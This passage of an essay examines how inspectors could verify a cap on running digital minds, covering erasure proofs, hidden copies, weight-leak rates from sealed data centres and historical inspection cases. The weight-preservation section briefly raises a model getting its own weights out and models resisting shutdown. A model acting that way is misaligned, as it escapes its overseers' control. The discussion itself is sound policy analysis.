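An owner might admit to having a copy and agree to delete it. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) shows how a small device, such as a sensor, could prove that it had erased its memory. An inspector's computer sends the device exactly as many random bits as its memory can hold. The device stores them all and then sends them back. A device that returns every bit had no room left for anything else, as in the test for spare memory in declared machines.

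Perito and Tsudik's proof holds regardless of how fast the device can calculate, but it requires that the inspector knows the true size of the memory, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help during the test. With outside help, the device could send the random bits to a neighbour and retrieve them later. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this last condition by allowing the device a helper, as long as communication with the helper is slow enough for the inspector to notice the delay.

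The basic method is slow for large stores because the inspector must send as much data as the store can hold and then receive it all back. This takes more than two days for a 125-terabyte store on a 10-gigabit line. Perito and Tsudik suggest having the device return only a short code computed from the bits, but this gives up the unconditional guarantee. Other protocols also reduce the work, but one of them erases only a small fraction of the memory, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025).

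*Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* (2025) cites earlier work which found that overwriting a solid-state drive may leave 4% to 75% of the data intact, because the drive's controller decides where each write goes. The surest way to destroy the data is to shred the drive while an inspector watches.

### Why no test can rule out another copy

Suppose two owners each have a drive holding the same digital mind, and one of them also has a second copy on a drive that the inspectors don't know about. Both wipe the known drive in front of the inspectors. The owner with the hidden drive can pass any test the other owner can, because the hidden drive changes nothing about the known one. Better cryptography cannot fix this. The inspectors could tell the two owners apart only by finding the hidden drive or hearing about it from somebody.

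The argument depends on data being easy to copy, which quantum data is not. A single particle can carry one bit in its state, such as the polarisation of a photon, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly. Broadbent and Islam (2019) used this in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* to design a message whose recipient can prove that they have deleted it.

The sender stores a random bit in each of many particles, choosing one of two ways at random for each. Bits stored the first way mask the message, and bits stored the second way are check bits. Each type needs its own kind of measurement, and the wrong kind destroys the bit. The recipient doesn't know which particles hold which type. To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle the way check bits require and reports the results. If the reported check bits match the sender's, the masking bits are almost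 certainly gone. A cheat who had measured 100 check particles the wrong way would have to guess each bit, and would get them all right about once in 10^30 attempts.

The sender must withhold the decryption key until the recipient has sent the proof, because a recipient who already had the key could read the message and still produce a valid proof. The method therefore suits a company that stores a backup it cannot open, but not a computer that has run the mind, because an ordinary computer has to decrypt a mind to run it and can then save an ordinary copy.

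*Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to users who want a quantum cloud service to delete their files, using only ordinary messages between user and service. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) lists schemes that add certified deletion to homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. In principle, a data centre could then run a mind it couldn't read and later prove that it had deleted the mind. But encoding Hanson's 10^15 bits directly would take at least 10^15 particles, and today's quantum processors hold thousands at most.

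Inspectors could get some assurance that new minds created in a data centre they had monitored from the start had not been copied out of it. V3's weights would take about 34 years to escape at 5 kilobits a second, the leak rate MIRI considered for sealed data centres, and a brain of Hanson's size would take more than 6,000 years. Monitoring would give no assurance about copies made before it began.

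### Smallpox vials and bomb designs

An inventory can miss a stock even if nobody hides it. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, it recommended that only two laboratories keep the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. On 1 July 2014 a scientist clearing out a shared cold room near Washington found 12 cardboard boxes that did not belong to him. They held 327 vials, six of them labelled as forms of the smallpox virus.

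The FDA (2016), the American drug regulator that used the room, investigated but could not establish who had filled the vials or how the boxes got there. The labels suggested that the vials were filled between 1946 and 1964. The scientist recalled that the room already had things in it when he started using it in 1992. The FDA had not made a complete inventory in 1980, or in 2003, when the United States introduced a register of dangerous germs. After the discovery it searched every storage area, including those where nobody expected to find anything. The American disease control agency found that virus from at least two of the vials could still grow.

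Bomb designs are a closer parallel, because they are also information. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003. According to Albright, Khan had sold Libya blueprints and manuals for a Chinese warhead, and the IAEA sealed these documents and moved them to Washington. But the IAEA warned in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report on Libya, that Khan's network held much of its sensitive information in electronic form, including information on weapon design. The agency could verify that Libya had not diverted its declared uranium, but it had no comparable way to check who else had the files.

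The designs the Swiss seized were more advanced than Libya's. The Swiss destroyed them, but the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* reports that the design had also turned up on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. The Tinners would not say where they had stored other copies, and a senior IAEA official told Albright that others must have received the designs. Albright also warned that destroying the files could weaken the case against the Tinners, because their lawyers could now claim the files would have cleared them.

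V3's weights are about 670 times larger than the Tinners' files, but both fit on one memory card. If governments cannot rule out hidden copies of a bomb design, they have little hope of ruling out hidden copies of a digital mind.

The spread of the designs was serious, but it did not lead to many new bombs. The Independent quoted an IAEA official as saying that "the genie is out of the bottle", but also reported that nuclear experts think building a bomb takes the infrastructure of a state. The inspection system can still work after designs have spread because it controls the uranium and plutonium, which nobody can copy.

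### Files as latent capacity

A mind's file is likewise useless without hardware. When Shulman and Bostrom describe how easily software can be copied, they add the condition "provided computer hardware is available." If a hidden mind needs h H100-equivalents and somebody has H of them undeclared, the number of minds they could run is

N = H / h

as long as they have at least one file. With 16 H100s they could run about 85 instances of V3, whether they had one copy of the weights or a thousand. With no file they could run none. Inspectors can never establish that there is no file, so the safest course is to assume that there is one and work on H.

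Counting files would often mislead inspectors about how many minds are running. A collector might keep the files of 1,000 different people at Hanson's size, on memory cards with a total volume of about 10 litres, but have no hardware to run any of them. Somebody with a single copy of V3 and a hall of 10,000 H100s could run 53,000 minds. The number of files does matter when each one is a different person, because every file then puts another person at risk, while a thousand copies of one file put only one person at risk.

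The latent capacity of a stock of files also grows as computers improve. Iran's enriched uranium would make no more bombs in 2036 than in 2026 unless somebody enriched it further. But if the memory on a chip doubled every three years, a brain that needs 1,600 H100s today would need only about 160 of the best chips in ten years. Minds run more slowly would need even fewer.

Loading a mind takes hours at most, so inspectors would have to make starting one difficult beforehand. At a declared data centre, hundreds of gigabytes of data would normally have to cross a monitored cable before a new kind of mind could run. On undeclared hardware, this approach can work only as well as the chip register and the search for buildings, so it is weak against AI minds that fit on a desktop computer.

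Lawful copies are easier to control. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a key into parts so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it, while any fewer reveal nothing about it. A licensing body could require owners to encrypt every backup with a key split among the owner, the licensing body and a guardian the mind had chosen. Any two of them could then start the copy. An owner could not secretly run extra copies, and officials could not keep a mind switched off if both the owner and the guardian objected. The rule would not control undeclared copies or copies made before the encryption.

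### Whether keeping a copy should break the cap

A stored file has no experiences, earns no wages and casts no vote, so it causes none of the harms that a cap on running minds is meant to prevent. There are also good reasons to keep files. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wanted to be able to run old models again, and it also cited possible harm to the models, though it called this its most speculative reason. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through its full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026). If a law counted such models as minds and stored files as instances, every retired model would use up part of the cap.

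Bostrom and Shulman add an argument from fairness. Developers may have to restrict early AI systems for public safety, and may later owe them compensation. If developers keep copies of those systems, society can compensate them once it is safe to do so. Bostrom and Shulman expect that companies following ordinary software practice would erase old digital minds to make room for better ones, which would mean very large numbers of short lives. A cap that counted stored copies as well as running ones would push companies to erase more.

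Deleting a copy could be a serious wrong. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person called Shriya who pays for a yearly backup. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later her friends meet a restored Shriya who remembers nothing of the last five months. He suggests that her death is a matter of degree, since restoring her from a five-month-old backup loses little, while restoring her from a childhood one would be much more like dying. Anyone who secretly deletes the backup wrongs her by putting her at risk, even if she never needs it. Schwitzgebel doesn't settle how serious the wrong is, but it is clearly worse if the backup is all that remains of her.

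*Model weight preservation* doubts that keeping the weights of today's AI models would help anyone survive. If the mind is a particular conversation, or the model as it runs on a particular machine, then stored weights may help it no more than a DNA sample helps a dead person. The post concedes that weights, unlike DNA, hold most of a model's psychology. It also considers the view that a mind can live on in a copy whose psychology it caused. A backup of an emulated person would meet that condition, so the doubt is much stronger for current language models than for Shriya.

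The case against keeping copies rests on safety. In *On model weight preservation* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a company finding that a model it has released can help people build biological weapons. If the company keeps the weights, a thief could steal them or the model could get them out, so he thinks Anthropic should not have promised to preserve weights. He also rejects the argument that preservation makes models less likely to resist being shut down, since nobody should deploy a model that they have to appease. *Model weight preservation* finds the worry about theft fairly compelling and suggests that a promise with safety exceptions would be more believable.

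Häggström's objection applies to dangerous files and would justify destroying some of them, but it does not show that every stored copy should count against a cap. A reasonable law could require owners to declare their copies without counting them against the cap. Failing to declare a copy would be a reporting offence, with a much heavier penalty if the owner also had undeclared hardware to run it on.

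Officials would still have to decide what to do with the undeclared copies they seized. Deleting a stolen copy of a person who is alive and running elsewhere might be what that person wants, but deleting the last copy of a captive would kill them. Officials could seldom tell which case they faced, because they cannot prove whether other copies exist. Keeping every seized file would create a store that thieves would want to rob. A legislature could hold back some licences under the cap, so that officials could run a seized mind somewhere safe and ask it what it wanted.

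## What a search that finds nothing can prove

Suppose inspectors have counted the chips, checked the declared data centres, studied the satellite images and followed up every tip, and have found no unlicensed minds. How confidently they can tell the government that there are none depends on how likely hidden minds were before the search and how likely the search was to find any that existed.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

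Call the first probability p and the second d. If the search finds nothing, the probability that hidden minds exist anyway is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The formula for the chance that a clean result is wrong comes from counting cases. Imagine 1,000 countries, each with a 10% chance of hiding minds, and a search that finds hidden minds nine times in ten. About 100 of the countries are hiding minds, and inspectors catch about 90 of them. The other 10 get a clean result, and so do the 900 countries with nothing to hide. So 10 of the 910 clean results are wrong, or about 1%. If half of the countries are hiding minds and the search catches only half of those, 250 of the 750 clean results are wrong, or one third.

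The formula assumes that inspectors clear up every false alarm. If a test flags 10,000 innocent electricity customers, inspectors have to visit all of them before they can conclude that the search found nothing.

When a search finds no hidden minds, the chance that some exist depends on how likely they were before the search, as well as on how good the search was. Suppose the search had a 95% chance of finding any that existed. If hidden minds were as likely as not beforehand, we can be about 95% sure that there are none. If they were 90% likely, the chance that they exist is still 31%.

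The effect of repeated searches is easier to follow in odds. A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that hidden minds exist by 1 − d, where d is the chance that the search would have found them if they existed. Starting from even odds, seven independent searches that each had a d of 50% and found nothing would bring the odds down to 1 to 128, a probability of just under 1%.

Nobody has a good way to choose p, the probability before a search that hidden minds exist, because nobody has ever searched for them. A trusting government might put p at 1% and a suspicious one at 50%. If a search with a 90% chance of detecting hidden minds (d) found nothing, the first government would believe there was a 0.1% chance that they exist, and the second a 9% chance. An inspecting body would therefore do better to publish d than to announce a verdict, since each reader could then use their own p.

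A clean result also goes out of date. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone in the country starts hiding minds, the 1% in the first example grows to about 15% in three years. For stored copies, d is close to zero, so a search that finds none leaves p almost unchanged.

### Clean above a certain size

A search has a different d for every size of violation. Suppose inspectors examine a random 10% of the racks in a country's declared data centres and always recognise hidden work when they see it. The table assumes that each violation had a 10% chance of existing before the search.

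| Hidden work | What it could run | Chance that the search finds it | Chance that it exists after a clean search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rack | about 170 instances of DeepSeek's V3 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 racks | about 1,700 instances of V3 | 65% | 4% |
| 50 racks | one emulated brain of Hanson's size, or about 8,500 instances of V3 | 99.5% | 0.06% |

The same search has almost ruled out a hidden emulated brain running at full speed on H100s, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a single rack of AI minds is hidden. Its chance of success passes 90% only when at least 22 racks are hidden. The inspectors could honestly report that they would probably have detected 22 or more racks, but not that the data centres contain no hidden minds.

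Inspectors also have to estimate d. They can calculate it for random sampling, but for satellite images or informers they would need trials. A government could set up decoy sites without telling the inspectors where they were. If the inspectors found 18 out of 20, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends such trials for AI treaties. It proposes that the parties agree beforehand on which ways of cheating to test, disclose who funds the trials, have other teams repeat the work, and publish the range of uncertainty with the result. Even then, a trial only measures how well inspectors find the kinds of site its designers thought of.

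### Methods that fail together

Five methods that each find 70% of hidden sites would together find 99.8% of them if their failures were independent, because a site would have to escape all five. If one hidden site in five used so little power that heat, electricity records, cooling equipment, noise and satellite images would not reveal it, each method could still find 70% overall by finding 87.5% of the other sites. The five together would then find just under 80%, and a sixth method of the same kind would add almost nothing.

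A second search method adds more if it would fail for a different reason than the first. A chip register would still show chips missing if the site used little power, and an informer might know about a site whose chips never appeared in the register. But a government that wanted to hide minds could falsify its power company's records, chip register and customs data at the same time, and could frighten potential informers. Information the government does not control, such as foreign satellite images and foreign chip makers' sales records, is therefore more useful than another domestic source.

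### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a final chance to prove that it had disarmed, and inspectors returned after an absence of nearly four years. A UN commission under Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for a nuclear programme.

By the time they left on 18 March 2003, Blix's teams had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq had begun to destroy, and a few empty chemical warheads. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. ElBaradei reported on 7 March that his inspectors had seen no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Blix was more cautious, because Iraq could not account for large amounts of material from before 1991, including about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. He told the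 Security Council that it should not conclude that the agent existed, but that he could not rule it out.

The two men had searched for things of different sizes. A nuclear programme needs factories, so a search that finds none is strong evidence that there is no programme. A search that finds no anthrax is weaker evidence, because a store of it can fit in a truck.

The American government did not believe the results. Vice President Dick Cheney had said in August 2002 that there was no doubt Iraq had such weapons and that new inspections might give false comfort. After ElBaradei's report, Cheney said ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began on 20 March 2003.

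Someone who was 95% sure beforehand that Iraq had the weapons, and who gave the inspectors a 50% chance of finding them if they existed, should still have been 90% sure after a clean search. That calculation is sound, but the initial confidence rested on poor evidence, some of which was less independent than it looked. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that four sources had described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons, but the claim depended mainly on one Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying.

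Officials were also too ready to explain an empty site as skilful concealment. Attributing every failure to find weapons to concealment treats d as effectively zero, so a search that finds nothing can't change anyone's mind. Blix's teams had visited sites that foreign intelligence agencies recommended and found no chemical or biological weapons there. If the intelligence was good, those visits had a high chance of finding weapons, so finding none should have considerably lowered confidence in the intelligence.

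After the invasion, the United States, Britain and Australia sent the Iraq Survey Group, with more than a thousand staff, to search Iraq while their armies controlled it. The group could question captured officials and read their files. Its main report, in the autumn of 2004, concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible signs that production had resumed. The nuclear programme had also ended in 1991. Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended, and had let others wonder what he had, partly to deter Iran.

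Iraq destroyed weapons without witnesses, so it could not prove their destruction when it needed to. Someone who wiped an illegal copy of a mind with nobody watching would be in the same position.

The Survey Group's negative finding also did not rule out small quantities. The group found a small number of old chemical munitions and expected that more might turn up. The New York Times reported in 2014 that American and Iraqi troops had found about 5,000 of them between 2004 and 2011. These were corroded leftovers from before 1991, and the group's conclusion about production still stands.

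### How much doubt to accept

The IAEA's glossary says that absolute assurance is impossible and that the agency aims for "credible assurances" instead. In its statistical tests, the agency treats finding no significant loss as equivalent to concluding that no diversion took place, and it calls the chance that this is wrong the non-detection probability. It does not publish a probability for any country, but decides whether the evidence supports a conclusion, such as the "broader conclusion". It reviews that decision every year, which limits how out of date a clean result can become.

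What probability of non-detection is acceptable is a political question, and it was central to the negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could record underground explosions from far away, but could not always tell them from earthquakes. In 1958 Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and estimated that 170 monitoring posts would detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The United States also wanted to send inspectors to the sites of doubtful events.

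The usual American figure was 20 inspections a year, based on checking a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. The Soviet Union offered three in August 1960, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. American officials came to regard eight to ten as enough to deter cheating, and by February 1963 the United States was asking for seven while the Soviet Union talked of two or three. Burr and Montford report that President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

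The United States and the Soviet Union even disagreed about how many inspections the Americans had offered. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote in December 1962 that he accepted an American offer of two to four. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, insisted he had mentioned eight to ten. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that the conversations were informal and that no interpreter was present.

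Suppose inspectors chose among 100 doubtful events at random and always recognised a nuclear test when they reached the site. If one event was a test, 20 inspections would have a 20% chance of finding it, seven would have 7% and three 3%. If the Soviet Union held ten secret tests in a year, the chance of catching at least one would be about 90% with 20 inspections, 53% with seven and 27% with three. Inspectors would do better if they picked the most suspicious events.

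Neither government could use seismology to decide whether 27% was too low. Daley describes both three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would accept an "imperfect" system because it would still discourage cheating, while conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. Khrushchev wanted to keep the number low because he thought inspectors would spy, and he wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak his country was.

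On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of even two or three inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed that August banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. The negotiators had kept the parts of the ban that each side could check from outside and dropped the part that needed inspectors. A legislature could similarly forbid only undeclared populations of digital minds large enough to find, but that law would not protect a mind held captive alone.

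Daley expects similar disputes over AI treaties and warns that opponents can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. Opponents of the test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and the opponents tended to assume the conditions that made it easiest. Daley also describes a vicious circle in which states restrict inspectors because they fear spying, the restrictions leave doubt, and critics use the doubt to demand more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. Owners who object to searches of their private computers could easily set off the same circle.

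### Deterring instead of proving

Daley concludes, "We will not prove the negative." He would have inspectors aim to catch serious cheating early enough for others to respond. Game theorists have studied a related aim since the 1960s, and many of their first studies were about the test ban. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes a game between an inspector and somebody who may gain by breaking a rule. The inspector looks for a scheme that ideally makes breaking the rule a bad choice.

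Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat inspection as an extension of ordinary statistical testing. The extension is necessary because a violator, unlike a chemist's sample, studies the inspectors and adapts to pass the test.

The simplest version needs only two amounts of money. If a company gains G from hiding minds undiscovered and loses L if inspectors catch it, hiding them stops paying when

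d > G / (G + L)

A 10% chance of discovery is enough to deter a company that would gain 1 million dollars if undetected and lose 9 million if caught. If it would lose only 1 million, the chance has to be 50%. A legislature can therefore make up for weak inspections with heavier penalties, up to a point. If the chance of discovering a stored copy is one in a thousand, the penalty must be about a thousand times the gain.

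Inspectors also have to keep inspecting when they expect to find nothing. Suppose that an inspection costs $10,000, always uncovers hidden minds, and prevents $1 million of harm if there are any. If inspectors go out only when the risk seems to justify the cost, game theory predicts that companies will cheat about 1% of the time. If companies cheated less, inspections would cost more than the harm they prevented, so inspectors would cut back and cheating would become profitable again. If inspectors instead publicly promise to visit slightly more than 10% of companies whatever they expect to find, and keep that promise, cheating is never profitable.

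This affects how to interpret a search that finds nothing, because p, the probability people gave to a violation before the search, should already be low if would-be violators know that the inspectors are good. A government that inspects seriously every year therefore has some justification for starting from a lower p than one that has just begun inspecting.

Cryptographers use a similar idea. In 2007 Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell defined a covert adversary as one who is willing to cheat but not to get caught. A system built against such an adversary only has to catch cheating with a reasonable probability, which is much more efficient than making cheating impossible. Repeated checks also help, since a violator who runs a 2% risk of discovery every day has an 87% chance of being discovered within 100 days.

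Deterrence works only on people who weigh the risk against the gain. Someone who keeps a captive mind out of cruelty may not think about fines, and a government that hides minds may believe nobody can punish it. Baker adds that weak verification can push states to cheat first, because each expects the others to cheat. That could easily happen if hidden digital workers gave a country an economic advantage.

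### Is a rule worth making if nobody can prove compliance?

A critic of the cap could argue that a state should not make a rule if nobody can show that people are obeying it. Honest owners would bear the cost, and cheats would profit from having fewer competitors. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a bad precedent because it has no standing inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

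The usual reply is that almost no law comes with proof of perfect compliance. The British tax authority estimates that about 5% of the tax due goes unpaid, and nobody proposes to abolish taxation for that reason. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 50 million people were living in modern slavery in 2021, though international law forbids slavery everywhere. A law that some people break still lets the police act when they find a violation, gives victims a legal claim, and tells people who want to behave well what they must do.

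This reply works well for a cap meant to protect wages, elections and public budgets, because the violations a search is most likely to miss are also the least harmful. The Soviet example is less worrying here, since a few hidden workers cannot do the enormous damage that a secret weapons programme can do with little material.

The reply is much weaker if the purpose is to protect the minds themselves. A smaller violation is still harder to find, but each victim suffers just as much and may have nobody to report them missing.

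A single crime could also be far larger than any a human kidnapper can commit. If a clean search leaves even a 1% chance that somebody is running 1,000 captive minds at ten times human speed, the expected mistreatment is 100 subjective years per calendar year. Few governments would accept that risk.

The rule is still worth keeping, because without it the captives would be no safer, and an inspector who found them might have no right to free them. But a government that relied on the comparison with tax or theft would be claiming too much. Searching harder would not fix the problem, since the government could hardly examine every private computer. It would have more control earlier, before copies leave the data centre where the mind was created. Anyone who finds the remaining risk intolerable therefore has a good argument for delaying the creation of easily copied minds, at least until their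 makers can show that no file has got out.
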